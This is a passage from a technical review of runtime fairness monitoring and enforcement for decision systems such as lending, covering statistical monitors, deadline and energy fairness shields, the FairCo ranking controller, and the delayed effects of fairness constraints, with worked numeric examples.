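In their lending example, the monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so each outcome moves the group's average by a known amount. The monitor needs the group, score, decision and repayment for every applicant, and its guarantee holds only at a single time. In simulations, a bank that only maximized profit produced a fairer distribution of scores in the long run than one that also gave both groups equal opportunity. Equal opportunity can lead to more defaults, which lower borrowers' scores. A monitor that tracked only acceptance rates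 would miss this effect.

### Tests of the monitors

The monitors are fast. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, the monitor for observed chains took 13 to 54 microseconds per update in simulations of lending and college admissions. Its 95% intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centered on the true values. Henzinger and colleagues report 3 microseconds for the changing credit scores and 28 for a system that divides its attention among several locations to discover incidents.

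The number of decisions is a bigger obstacle. Henzinger and colleagues also simulated a lending process with 171 hidden states, for which a general formula gave a mixing-time limit of about 170,590 steps. After about 700 million steps, the estimate of the demographic parity gap had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value, from −1 to 1. They calculate that an error of ±0.1 would take about 10¹² observations. That is over 100,000 times the 9 million mortgage applications that Bhutta and colleagues studied.

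Much of this comes from conservative mathematical bounds. An acceptance rate is a ratio of two estimates, and dividing them magnifies the errors. A measure that avoids division, the share of all observations that are acceptances from A minus the share that are acceptances from B, would take about 4 billion observations. The width of the intervals also depends on the limit used for the mixing time. In a second test, a random walk between the corners of a cube, the general formula gave a limit of 204.94 steps, while a sharp limit was 7.45. Using the general formula makes the intervals about five times as wide.

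All these experiments used single-time intervals, so anytime versions would need even more data. The simulated processes also satisfied the monitors' assumptions by design, so the tests support the mathematics and the software but can't show whether real lending behaves like a Markov chain.

### Missing groups

The monitors of Henzinger and co-authors use each applicant's group as an input, but a lender may not have recorded it. The lender can still calculate the range of possible gaps between the groups' acceptance rates without further assumptions. Suppose it has accepted 270 of 450 applicants known to be from A, 225 of 450 known to be from B, and 55 of 100 whose group is unknown. If those 55 were all from A and the 45 rejected applicants of unknown group were all from B, A's acceptance rate would be 19 points higher than B's. In the opposite case, it would be 1 point lower. Not knowing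 the group of 10% of applicants therefore leaves a range of 20 points, before any allowance for chance.

A company can also infer group membership, as Meta has done with race in delivering housing ads. Errors in the inference tend to make a gap look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the inference mislabels a random 20% of each, a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.06. A company that knows the error rate can correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.6, although this also widens the error bar by two-thirds. The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions, for example when the company infers race from neighborhoods that also differ in income.

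An auditor can avoid the problem by submitting prepared profiles whose group membership is known, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues do. This tests how the classifier treats those profiles, but the people who apply may differ from them.

### Late outcomes

Demographic parity depends only on groups and decisions, so a monitor can check it immediately. Error rates and equal opportunity also depend on outcomes, which can take months to arrive. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this delay but assume for simplicity that outcomes arrive immediately.

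A lender can check older decisions, but only once it knows every outcome in a batch. With one-year loans, a default may become known after three months, while full repayment takes twelve. If the lender used outcomes as they came in, it would overestimate the default rate at first. By the time the batch is complete, the result describes the system as it was a year ago.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies what a company can monitor in the meantime, such as changes in the inputs or in the model's scores. The test used about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes and delays of 30 to 180 days. Together, these signals detected every change that affected the inputs. They missed every change in which the same kinds of transactions became more or less likely to be fraudulent. No method can detect such a change from inputs alone, and fraudsters exploit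 this by imitating legitimate transactions.

Another option is to estimate accuracy from the model's own predicted probabilities. This works if the predictions match outcomes, so that, for example, 80% of borrowers with a predicted repayment chance of 80% do repay. Solozobov points out that the method becomes unreliable when predictions stop matching outcomes, and usually overestimates the model's accuracy. The study doesn't cover fairness, where another risk is that the predictions become unreliable for only one group.

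### Refused applicants

Some outcomes never arrive. For example, a refused borrower has no loan to repay. In the simulated lending process with observed states, repayment likewise appears only after an approval.

In the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, the lender's records show 20 repaid loans in A and 16 in B, but not whether the 20 people from A and 30 from B whom it refused would have repaid. If none of the refused applicants from A would have repaid, the lender accepted 100% of the group's good borrowers, but if all of them would have, it accepted only 50%. For B, the range is 35% to 100%. The true equal opportunity gap was zero, but the records are compatible with a 65-point advantage for A or a 50-point advantage for B. The lender can still compare acceptance rates, and repayment rates among the people it accepted, but neither shows whether it refused good borrowers from one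 group more often.

To find out, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approved 5% of them, each would stand for 20 similar applicants in the estimate. The audits of Chugg and colleagues allow for data collected this way, even if the selection probabilities change over time. The lender would have to accept some extra defaults, and the error bars would be wide because a few borrowers represent many. The method also can't cover applicants who have no chance of approval, so a lender with a strict credit score cutoff would have to make exceptions.

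## How can group fairness be guaranteed by a deadline?

A fairness shield can overturn a classifier's decisions. Where the law allows decisions to depend on group membership, the shields that Cano and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 can guarantee that the gap between two groups is within a limit after a fixed number of decisions, in every possible run. This guarantee doesn't require a good estimate of the classifier's hidden probabilities, which can take thousands of decisions to obtain, but a better estimate helps the shield overturn fewer decisions.

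### Minimizing the cost

Let T be the number of decisions before the deadline and κ the limit on the gap. Cano and colleagues combine a hard requirement with a soft one:

- Hard: in every run of T decisions, the final gap is at most κ.
- Soft: among all shields that meet the hard requirement, choose one with the lowest expected total cost of interventions.

The gap may exceed κ before the deadline, as long as the shield can still bring it back.

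To find the best shield, an algorithm gives every possible situation a value v, which is the lowest expected cost from that point to the deadline. At the deadline, v is 0 if the gap is at most κ and infinite if it is larger. The algorithm then works backward. For a situation before the deadline, it considers each possible next applicant x, who arrives with probability θ(x) and whose recommendation costs c to overturn:

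v(now) = sum over x of θ(x) × min{ v(after following the recommendation), c + v(after overturning it) }

During the run, the shield compares the two terms in the braces for the actual applicant and picks the option with the smaller term. The infinite cost makes the limit strict, because no reduction in intervention cost can outweigh it.

### A four-decision example

Suppose a lender may accept at most two of its next four applicants. The classifier recommends acceptance with a chance of 0.5 each time, and each overturned decision costs 1. This requirement involves only one count, so the whole value table is small:

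| Acceptances so far | Before decision 1 | Before decision 2 | Before decision 3 | Before decision 4 | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | – | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 or more | – | – | – | ∞ | ∞ |

The algorithm fills in the table from right to left. Before decision 4, with two acceptances already used, the classifier has a 50% chance of recommending a third acceptance. The shield must then overturn that recommendation at a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.5.

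Before decision 3, if one acceptance has been used and the classifier recommends another, the shield can follow or overturn the recommendation. Following it leads to the value 0.5, while overturning it costs 1 and leads to the value 0, so the shield follows it. A recommended rejection leads to 0, so the average is 0.25. If two acceptances have been used, the shield must overturn a recommended acceptance, for a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A recommended rejection leads to 0.5, so the average is 1.

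A direct calculation confirms that the expected number of interventions at the start is 0.375. The classifier recommends three acceptances in 4 of the 16 equally likely sequences, each of which needs one intervention, and four acceptances in 1 sequence, which needs two. The average is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 16 = 0.375.

The best shield therefore does nothing until the lender has used both acceptances, and then rejects everyone. Overturning the first acceptance would raise the expected cost from 0.625 to 1.125, because the intervention would often turn out to be unnecessary. Waiting concentrates the interventions on late applicants, and Cano and colleagues call this kind of enforcement abrupt in *Energy Shields for Fairness*.

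Waiting isn't always best when some decisions cost more to overturn than others. Cano and colleagues give the example of a company that screens 50 candidates and allows a gap of at most 0.2 between speakers of two languages. After 48 candidates, it has accepted 12 of 24 speakers of language A and 17 of 24 speakers of B, a gap of 0.208. The classifier now recommends accepting another speaker of B. There are two options:

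- Accept the candidate. The gap rises to 0.22. The shield will have to intervene if the classifier then recommends accepting a speaker of B or rejecting a speaker of A.
- Reject the candidate. The gap falls to 0.18, and the company can follow any recommendation on the last candidate.

If both languages and both recommendations are equally likely for the last candidate, accepting now leads to a later intervention half the time. Overturning the current recommendation is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an average later intervention. If the cost reflects the classifier's confidence, the shield will accept a strong candidate and may reject a borderline one.

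### Counts instead of histories

The simplest version of the algorithm would calculate a value for every possible history. Even if all interventions cost the same, each step has eight possibilities, because there are two groups, two recommendations and two final decisions. A run of 100 decisions has 8¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to process.

The final gap depends only on how many people from each group applied and how many from each group the system accepted, so two histories with the same four counts have the same value, regardless of the order of applicants or the shield's earlier interventions. The algorithm therefore needs only one table entry for each combination of counts. For runs of up to 100 decisions, there are about 4.6 million combinations. For T decisions, the work grows with T⁴ instead of exponentially.

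Cano and colleagues computed a demographic parity shield for 100 decisions in about one second with 30 megabytes of memory. An equal opportunity shield also has to track how many applicants turned out to be unqualified and which decision still awaits its outcome. Computing one for 75 decisions took 1.5 seconds but used 1.3 gigabytes.

Polynomial growth can still be a problem. A demographic parity table for 1,000 decisions would have about 42 billion entries, roughly 9,000 times as many as a table for 100 decisions. The exact method is therefore better suited to a hiring round or the decisions a small lender makes in a quarter than to those a large bank makes in a year.

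### Wrong estimates

The algorithm needs the probabilities θ(x) of future applicants and recommendations. According to Cano and colleagues, the fairness guarantee holds even if these are estimated wrongly, as long as the estimate gives nonzero probability to exactly the inputs that can occur. Henzinger and colleagues object that the algorithm requires precise knowledge of the probabilities, but it requires this only to achieve the lowest cost.

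This is because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. If a decision could lead to an unavoidable violation, the shield rules it out whether the estimated risk is one in two or one in a million. In the four-decision example, the shield would still reject everyone after two acceptances if it used a wrong estimate that the classifier accepts only 10% of applicants. The guarantee fails only if the estimate gives zero probability to something that can happen, because the shield then leaves that possibility out of its calculation.

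The guarantee also holds if the classifier or the mix of applicants changes during the run, since it covers every sequence of possible inputs. The calculated cost would then be wrong, however, because Cano and colleagues assume constant probabilities. They suggest the algorithm could be adapted to cases where past decisions affect who applies later.

Guaranteeing fairness for every possible sequence of applicants can force a shield into strange behavior. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the deadline comes after 100 decisions, and the first 99 applicants are all from group A. If the last applicant is from B, then B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1. The shield must allow for this by accepting either at most 9 or at least 90 of the 99 applicants from A. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests that designers could exclude unrealistic sequences from the guarantee. But some skewed sequences are common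 when one group is small. In the Bank Marketing dataset, about 7% of runs of 100 would contain nobody from the protected group, and about 19% would contain exactly one person.

### The loss of accuracy

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on Adult (incomes from US census data), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. No run with a shield broke the limit, compared with 44% of demographic parity runs and 65% of equal opportunity runs without one. Since the algorithm guarantees this result, the experiments are more useful for measuring its downsides.

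The table shows the average loss of accuracy at a limit of 0.1, relative to accuracy without a shield. The ranges cover five ways of training the classifier. For comparison, the last column shows the loss from rejecting everyone, calculated from the accuracy of the ordinary classifier and the share of negative labels in each dataset.

| Dataset and groups | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Rejecting everyone |
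|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.4–1.9% | 8–12% | 12% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 6.5–8.7% | 1.6–3.3% | 3% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.6–1.5% | 18–20% | 16% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.3–1.4% | 52–54% | 60% |

Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy only slightly in three of the four cases. Enforcing equal opportunity often reduced it a lot. On German Credit, for example, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from about 76% to about 34%. In all four cases, the equal opportunity shields did at best slightly better than rejecting everyone, and on COMPAS they did slightly worse.

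Equal opportunity counts only qualified applicants toward the gap, and the shield gets this information only after each decision. It has to allow for the possibility that no later applicant in the run will be qualified, which would make the current gap final. A guarantee at the deadline therefore requires the gap to stay within the limit throughout the run.

This leaves the shield almost no freedom at the start. Suppose it has rejected the first qualified applicant from each group. If it accepted the second one from A, A's rate would be 50% and B's 0%, a gap of 0.5 when the limit is 0.1. If it keeps rejecting qualified applicants, it can't safely accept one until the tenth from either group, when a single acceptance raises that group's rate to only 10%. The shield could also start by accepting everyone, but it would then face the same problem with its first rejection. In a run of 75 decisions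 on Adult, only about 19 people across both groups are qualified, so the shield has to treat nearly everyone alike for much of the run. At least a quarter of the shielded equal opportunity runs ended with almost no gap, which fits this explanation.

A looser limit reduces the loss. On German Credit with gender as the protected attribute, the equal opportunity loss fell to 36–38% at a limit of 0.15 and to 25–27% at 0.2.

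The demographic parity result on Bank Marketing is also odd, because rejecting everyone would have been perfectly fair and more accurate. The shields didn't do this because they minimize interventions rather than errors. They also relied on a crude estimate that the classifier was equally likely to recommend acceptance or rejection. That estimate was probably far off, since only 11% of the people in this dataset have a positive label. A better estimate might reduce the loss without affecting the guarantee.

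These figures measure accuracy against the labels in each dataset. As *Towards Responsible AI* points out, the labels may be biased, so a decision that counts as an error here isn't necessarily a worse one.

### Fair periods that add up to an unfair whole

A company may have to meet a limit at the end of every quarter, counting all decisions since the start. Restarting the same shield each quarter makes each quarter fair on its own, but does not guarantee that all the decisions together are fair.

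Cano and colleagues prove this with the extreme example described earlier for batches of 100, which works for periods of any length T. The gap is 0 in each period. Over both periods, each group has T applicants, but A has T − 1 acceptances and B only 1, so the gap is 1 − 2/T. (These counts follow *Towards Responsible AI*, which corrects a misprint in the extended version of the paper.)

Small changes in group size can be enough to break a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and each period has nine applicants:

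| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.10 |
| Period 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.10 |
| Both periods | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.11 |

A group's overall acceptance rate is the average of its rates in each period, weighted by how many of its members applied in that period. Here, more of A's applicants applied when acceptance rates were higher, and more of B's applied when they were lower. Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in each of several data sets reverses when they are combined, arises in the same way.

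### Three designs for recurring deadlines

Cano and colleagues propose three shields for recurring deadlines. Each guarantees that the whole record stays within the limit, but only under an assumption about how many people apply from each group.

Static-Fair restarts the same shield every period. It works if each group has the same number of applicants in every period, for example always 30 from A and 20 from B. The periods then have equal weight for both groups, so the overall gap can't exceed the average of the separate gaps. As the nine-applicant example shows, the guarantee can fail if the group sizes change by even one person.

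Static-BW, short for "bounded welfare," keeps both groups' acceptance rates within a fixed band, such as 0.45 to 0.55, in every period. Any weighted average of rates within the band is also within the band. If the band is no wider than κ, the gap between the groups' rates is at most κ in each period and over the whole record.

Static-BW needs enough applicants from each group, because an acceptance rate based on a few people may not be able to fall inside the band. A band of width 0.1 requires at least ten applicants from each group in every period. On the Adult dataset, a period of 50 decisions has a 98% chance of meeting this condition when the groups are men and women. When the groups are based on race, the chance is only 2%, because the smaller group makes up about 10% of the data. The band can also force needless interventions. A classifier that accepts 20% of both groups has no gap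 between them, but a shield with a band of 0.45 to 0.55 would have to overturn many of its rejections.

Dynamic calculates a new shield at the start of each period, using the counts from all earlier periods. It can correct an existing gap or take advantage of a good record. Let a and b be the total numbers of applicants from each group by the end of the new period. The guarantee requires that

1/a + 1/b ≤ κ + the gap at the start of the period.

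In the proof of this condition, the shield keeps both groups close to their current acceptance rates. It can accept only a whole number of people, so rounding may shift the rates by up to 1/a and 1/b. If the shield rounds the higher rate down and the lower one up, the gap first shrinks to zero and then grows in the other direction. The gap can therefore move by its current size plus κ before it exceeds the limit. With no initial gap and a limit of 0.1, 20 applicants from each group are enough.

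A small group can make the task impossible. Suppose the acceptance rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and in the first 100 decisions the system accepted 1 of 2 applicants from A and 49 of 98 from B. The next 99 applicants are all from B. If the 200th and last applicant is also from B, A's rate stays at 50%, so B's must be between 45% and 55%. If the last applicant is from A, A's rate becomes 33% or 67%, so B's must be between 28% and 38% or between 62% and 72%. The shield has to act on the 99 decisions before the last applicant's group is known, and no rate for B satisfies both conditions.

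When their assumptions fail beyond recovery, Static-BW and Dynamic stop intervening until the next period. A company that prefers unnecessary interventions to a violation would have to change this rule.

### Results over ten periods

Cano and colleagues simulated ten periods of 50 decisions, with 20 runs for each setting. They used only classifiers trained without a fairness method. The success rates, combined over all datasets and limits, were:

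| Design | Parity: assumption held | Parity: limit met | Equal opportunity: assumption held | Equal opportunity: limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair usually succeeded even though its assumption never held, so in practice the group sizes don't have to match exactly. Its perfect score on equal opportunity is less impressive, because it lost about as much accuracy as rejecting everyone would have. A system that rejects nearly everyone in each period also has a small gap between groups over all periods combined.

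The 100% in the row for Dynamic's parity assumption is hard to reconcile with the condition above. In Bank Marketing, two periods together contain fewer than three people from the protected group on average, so 1/a alone would usually be well above 0.3. The figure presumably comes from a looser check, such as whether the shield ever stopped intervening.

Dynamic was also the most accurate design for demographic parity. At a limit of 0.1, in the four settings from the accuracy table, its accuracy loss was 0.5% to 1.6%, while Static-Fair lost 2% to 7% and Static-BW lost 6% to 12%. For equal opportunity, Dynamic lost 2% to 9% and Static-Fair lost 3% to 62%. Static-BW lost only 3% to 11%, partly because it was so often inactive. Dynamic met every equal opportunity limit even though its assumption held only about half the time, which suggests that much of Static-Fair's loss comes from protecting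 against unlikely sequences.

Most of Dynamic's losses came in the early periods. As the record grows, each decision moves the acceptance rates less, so the shield has to intervene less often. But this also means that a very unfair period can have little effect on the overall gap. Suppose the system has accepted 200 of 400 applicants from each group, and in the next period it accepts all 25 applicants from A and rejects all 25 from B. The overall gap is then only 0.06, so a Dynamic shield with a limit of 0.1 could let this happen. Static-BW would prevent this if its assumption held, because it limits the gap in each period as well as in the whole record.

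The static designs calculate their table once, which makes them practical for fast decisions such as choosing online ads. Dynamic has to repeat the calculation every period, but banks can easily do this. Nobody has yet found an optimal shield for recurring deadlines. *Towards Responsible AI* conjectures that one exists, but that no computer with finite resources could calculate it.

All these shields are designed to make the final decision. If a person makes it instead, Cano and colleagues suggest using the shield to correct the classifier's recommendations before the person receives them. The shield could still count the final decisions, but it couldn't guarantee fairness, because the person might ignore its corrections.

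## How can a running average be steered to a long-run target?

The shields in the previous section work toward a deadline. A news site or an ad platform has no deadline, and its operator may want an average to approach a target and stay there. Engineers often solve such problems with proportional feedback, in which the correction grows with the error. For example, a simple cruise control opens the throttle wider the further the car falls below its set speed. Software can apply the same idea to a ranking or a classifier's decisions.

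### Feedback in rankings

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) applies proportional feedback to websites that learn from clicks how to rank items. Users mostly look at the top of a list, so a small difference in popularity can become a large difference in attention. In one of the paper's examples, 51% of users want to read a site's ten right-leaning articles and 49% want to read its ten left-leaning ones. Ranking by popularity puts all the right-leaning articles on top. If the chance that a user looks at position k is 1/log₂(k + 1), as in the paper's simulations, the average right-leaning article has a 45% chance of being seen and the average left-leaning one has a 25% chance.

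Their controller, FairCo, aims to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit, which is the average share of users who want its items. It sorts items by

estimated relevance + λ × accumulated shortfall.

The shortfall is how far an item's group has fallen behind the best-served group in exposure per unit of merit, summed over all earlier users. Morik and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

In the news example, exposure divided by merit is 0.89 for right-leaning articles and 0.51 for left-leaning ones, so the left-leaning group falls another 0.38 behind with each user. After six users the shortfall is 2.29 and the correction is 0.023. This exceeds the 0.02 difference in popularity, so the seventh user sees the left-leaning articles on top. That reduces the shortfall by 0.44, and the right-leaning articles return to the top for the eighth user. From then on the two groups mostly alternate at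 the top, and the shortfall never exceeds 2.4. The average disparity is the shortfall divided by the number of users, so after 1,000 users it is at most 0.0024, compared with 0.38 without the controller.

The general proof works the same way. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once a group's shortfall exceeds 1/λ, the correction outweighs any difference in relevance and the group moves to the top. The shortfall therefore stays bounded, and the average disparity shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of users. A larger λ corrects faster but can make the rankings swing back and forth.

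The proof assumes that the estimates of merit have settled and that moving a neglected group to the top reduces the disparity. The second assumption can fail. In the example, the bottom ten articles still get 55% as much exposure as the top ten. A group with less than 55% of the other's merit would therefore get more than its share even at the bottom, and no ranking could correct this.

Merit is also hard to estimate because articles that happen to get early clicks rise in the ranking and then get more clicks. FairCo divides each click by the chance that the user looked at that position. A click at position 10, where the chance is 29%, counts as about 3.5 clicks. In simulations with 30 news articles, estimates based on raw clicks stayed off by about 0.25, while the corrected estimates approached the true values.

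Morik and colleagues compared FairCo with ranking by raw clicks and ranking by corrected relevance. Only FairCo reduced unfairness substantially, and it made the rankings just slightly less useful to readers. FairCo also worked when the first users were all right-leaning, and in a test that ranked 100 films from five production companies. A slower method that solved an optimization problem for every user did no better. However, the choice of fairness measure mattered, because making clicks proportional to merit could make exposure less fair.

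In their 2026 paper on energy shields, Cano and colleagues describe *Fairness Shields* as the only work that enforces fairness at runtime, and energy shields as the first fairness shields with both short-term and long-term guarantees. But FairCo enforced fairness at runtime earlier, with a proof of long-run convergence. The second claim may still be correct because it covers only shields, and FairCo produces the ranking itself instead of overturning another program's decisions.

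### Energy shields

A simple shield for a running average overturns every decision that would take the average out of its target range, and no others. The chance that an applicant's decision is overturned can therefore jump from 0 to 100% from one decision to the next. An energy shield instead overturns decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from a chosen value.

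This value is called the pivot, κ. The probability comes from an energy function ζ, a smooth bowl-shaped curve that is 0 at the pivot and rises on both sides. Let μ be the average of all released decisions so far. The shield follows two rules:

- If μ is above κ, keep every rejection and overturn an acceptance with probability ζ(μ).
- If μ is at or below κ, keep every acceptance and overturn a rejection with probability ζ(μ).

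Suppose a classifier accepts 65% of applicants and the target is 50%. When μ is above the pivot, the next applicant is accepted with probability 0.65 × (1 − ζ(μ)). The average settles where this probability equals the average itself, which is called a fixed point. For a fixed point at 0.5, the equation is

0.65 × (1 − ζ(0.5)) = 0.5, so ζ(0.5) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23.

At the target, the shield has to overturn about 23% of acceptances, which is 15% of all decisions. One function with this value is ζ(μ) = 1 − exp(−26.2(μ − 0.4)²), which has its pivot at 0.4:

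| Average so far | Chance of overturning an acceptance | Chance that the next applicant is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.45 | 6% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 23% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 23% |

Below 0.5, the chance of acceptance is higher than the average, so the average tends to rise. Above 0.5 it tends to fall.

Cano and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the average converges to a target m if and only if the energy function has a specific value at m. For a classifier with acceptance rate p, this value is (p − m)/p if m is below p and (m − p)/(1 − p) if m is above p. The share of overturned decisions converges to the distance between p and m. No enforcer can reach m with a smaller share in the long run, because overturning one decision changes the number of acceptances by only one. If p is 0.15 away from a target of 0.5, for example, the enforcer overturns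 15% of decisions in the long run. Making the decisions alternate would also give an average of 0.5, but would overturn half of them.

If the classifier is biased, the pivot must lie beyond the target, on the far side from the classifier's own rate, because the shield doesn't intervene at the pivot. The energy function must also have the right height. Cano and colleagues simulated a classifier whose own rate was 65%, using two energy functions with a pivot of 0.4. Solving the fixed-point equation gives about 0.59 and 0.45, so both averages settle between 0.4 and 0.6, but neither at 0.5.

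With an energy shield, the distance to the target shrinks almost like 1/√t, which is slower than the 1/t rate at which FairCo's disparity shrinks. The shield is slower because it responds to the average, while FairCo responds to the accumulated total. If the target is 0.5, an average of 0.51 means one extra acceptance after 100 decisions and 100 extra after 10,000, but the shield makes the same correction in both cases.

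### The first few thousand decisions

Convergence in the long run doesn't prevent a bad first year. Cano and colleagues therefore also bound the probability that the average is outside a target range at decision t. If the fixed point is in the middle of the range and the margin on each side is w, the bound is

2 × exp(−t × w² / 32).

Suppose a classifier accepts 55% of applicants, the fixed point is 50%, and the average may lie between 40% and 60%, so the margin is 0.1. After 1,000 decisions the formula gives 1.46, which is useless as a limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. After 10,000 decisions it gives about 0.09.

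This bound applies to a single moment, so Cano and colleagues add up the bounds for that moment and every later one. In this example, the sum falls below 5% only after about 38,000 decisions. As stated, the theorem requires the target range to contain the classifier's own rate, so it doesn't cover a classifier with a rate of 65% and a target range of 40% to 60%.

The true risk is much smaller. After 1,000 tosses, even an unshielded fair coin would be outside this range in fewer than one in a billion runs. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the risk exactly for the early part of a run, by tracking the probability of every possible number of acceptances after each decision. They use the bound only for the rest of the run, which has no end. The computing time grows with the square of the length of the exact part. In their tests, they extended this part to 15,000 decisions.

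This calculation also helps them choose the energy function. They prove that a steeper function never increases the risk of leaving the range, so an algorithm can search a family of functions ordered by steepness for the gentlest one that keeps the risk below a chosen level.

### Comparison with deadline shields

For two groups, the shield tracks the difference between their acceptance rates. When group A's rate is too far above group B's, the shield randomly overturns some of A's acceptances and some of B's rejections.

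Cano and colleagues compared this version with two of the deadline designs, Static-Fair and Dynamic, on data about incomes, credit and reoffending. Each run had 500 people. The deadline designs had a limit of 0.15 on the demographic parity gap, checked after every 50 people. The energy shields had the same limit throughout the run and a stricter long-run limit of 0.075. The averages over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method were:

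| Design | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

Energy shields ended with the smallest gap, but they overturned about four times as many decisions as Dynamic. Dynamic also met its limit, with final gaps of at most 0.13. It stops correcting once the gap is acceptable, while an energy shield keeps correcting toward its stricter target. An organization that only has to stay below 0.15 would gain little from the extra 19 interventions per run.

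Part of the difference may come from how energy shields choose their interventions. Suppose 80% of applicants are from group A, and the classifier accepts 70% of them but only 40% of applicants from B. To close the gap, an energy shield overturns 23% of A's acceptances and 23% of B's rejections, which brings both rates to 54%. This changes about 16% of all decisions. Overturning half of B's rejections instead would raise B's rate to 70% to match A's and change only 6% of decisions, because B is the smaller group. Dynamic minimizes the expected cost within each period, so it can take advantage of this. An energy shield also doesn't consider the classifier's confidence, so it is as likely to reject a strong applicant as a borderline one.

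The energy shields did worst on German Credit with gender as the protected attribute. They overturned at most about one decision per run, and their final gaps were the largest of the three designs for all three training methods. One of these gaps was 0.095, above the long-run limit of 0.075. The long-run limit doesn't guarantee anything about the gap at the 500th decision, and the running limit of 0.15 still held.

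### Unknown and changing rates

The right energy function depends on the classifier's acceptance rate, which the shield may not know. If the rate is constant, the shield can estimate it from the classifier's recommendations, including those it overturned, and update the function after each one. Cano and colleagues prove that the average still converges to the target. In a simulation with a 65% acceptance rate, the average converged only slightly more slowly than when the shield knew the rate.

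If the rate changes unpredictably, for example because a company retrains its classifier, the shield can no longer guarantee convergence to one value, but it can still keep the average within a range in the long run. To find the upper end, suppose the classifier accepts everyone. The shield then lets through a share 1 − ζ(μ) of the acceptances, so the average can't settle above the point R where ζ(R) = 1 − R. The lower end L, where ζ(L) = L, corresponds to a classifier that rejects everyone.

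The width of this range depends on how steep the function is. For the shallow bowl ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)², which Cano and colleagues used in their simulations, the range is 25% to 75%. For the steeper function ζ(μ) = 1 − exp(−128(μ − 0.5)²), it is about 43% to 57%. These limits eventually hold however the classifier changes, but the theorem doesn't specify when.

As with the Dynamic design, a long record hides recent changes. If the classifier's acceptance rate jumps after 10,000 decisions, the average barely moves at first, so an energy shield hardly reacts.

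### Forgetting the past

Giving recent decisions more weight makes a controller react faster. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* studies a simple way to do this when a system repeatedly distributes a resource. For each person, the system stores

new memory = γ × old memory + latest benefit,

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the latest step counts, and with γ = 1, the whole past counts equally.

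If the benefit per step is at most 1, the memory never exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, however long the system runs. Without discounting, the memory can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps.

Large memory values are easy to store, but it is hard to learn what to do for every possible combination of them. If a learning algorithm rounds each memory to a whole number, two people's undiscounted memories can take about 100 million combinations of values after 10,000 steps. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces this to about 10,000. In the paper's experiments, a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, learned fair policies with discounting but failed to do so with the full history as the horizon grew.

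Discounting also changes what counts as fair. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. Suppose one unit is given at each step to whoever has the lower memory. With the full history, Bob gets the next ten units before Alice gets another. With γ = 0.9, Alice's memory is about 6.5 when Bob arrives and then fades, so Bob's memory catches up after he gets five units, and Alice stays about five units ahead in the actual totals.

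This seems reasonable if Alice's early units took nothing from Bob, who wasn't there. It is harder to defend if a lender favored one group for years, because with γ = 0.9 an advantage has only 0.5% of its original weight after 50 steps. Discounting also prevents the average from settling. With γ = 0.99, a discounted average of coin tosses keeps fluctuating about as much as an ordinary average of 200 tosses, so it can't meet a long-run target exactly.

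### Decisions that change later applicants

None of the controllers above account for how decisions change the applicants. A loan can affect whether someone qualifies for the next one, so equal acceptance rates now can leave applicants worse off later.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this with a model of one round of lending. In its simulation, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan can expect a profit only if that chance is above 80%. It refuses some people who would benefit, but every loan it chooses to make raises the borrower's expected score.

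Requiring equal acceptance rates can push the bank past the point where loans help. Suppose group A has 100 members, of whom 30 have a 90% chance of repaying and 70 have a 50% chance. A loan changes the expected score by +52.5 points for the first type and −37.5 for the second. If the bank lends to the best applicants first, the results are:

| Loans to group A | Average score change per member |
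|---|---|
| 30 | +15.75 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −3 |

Without a fairness requirement, the bank would make 30 loans. If it had to match an 80% acceptance rate in group B, group A's average score would fall, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. At 60 loans, the average would still rise, but by less than without the requirement, which they call relative harm.

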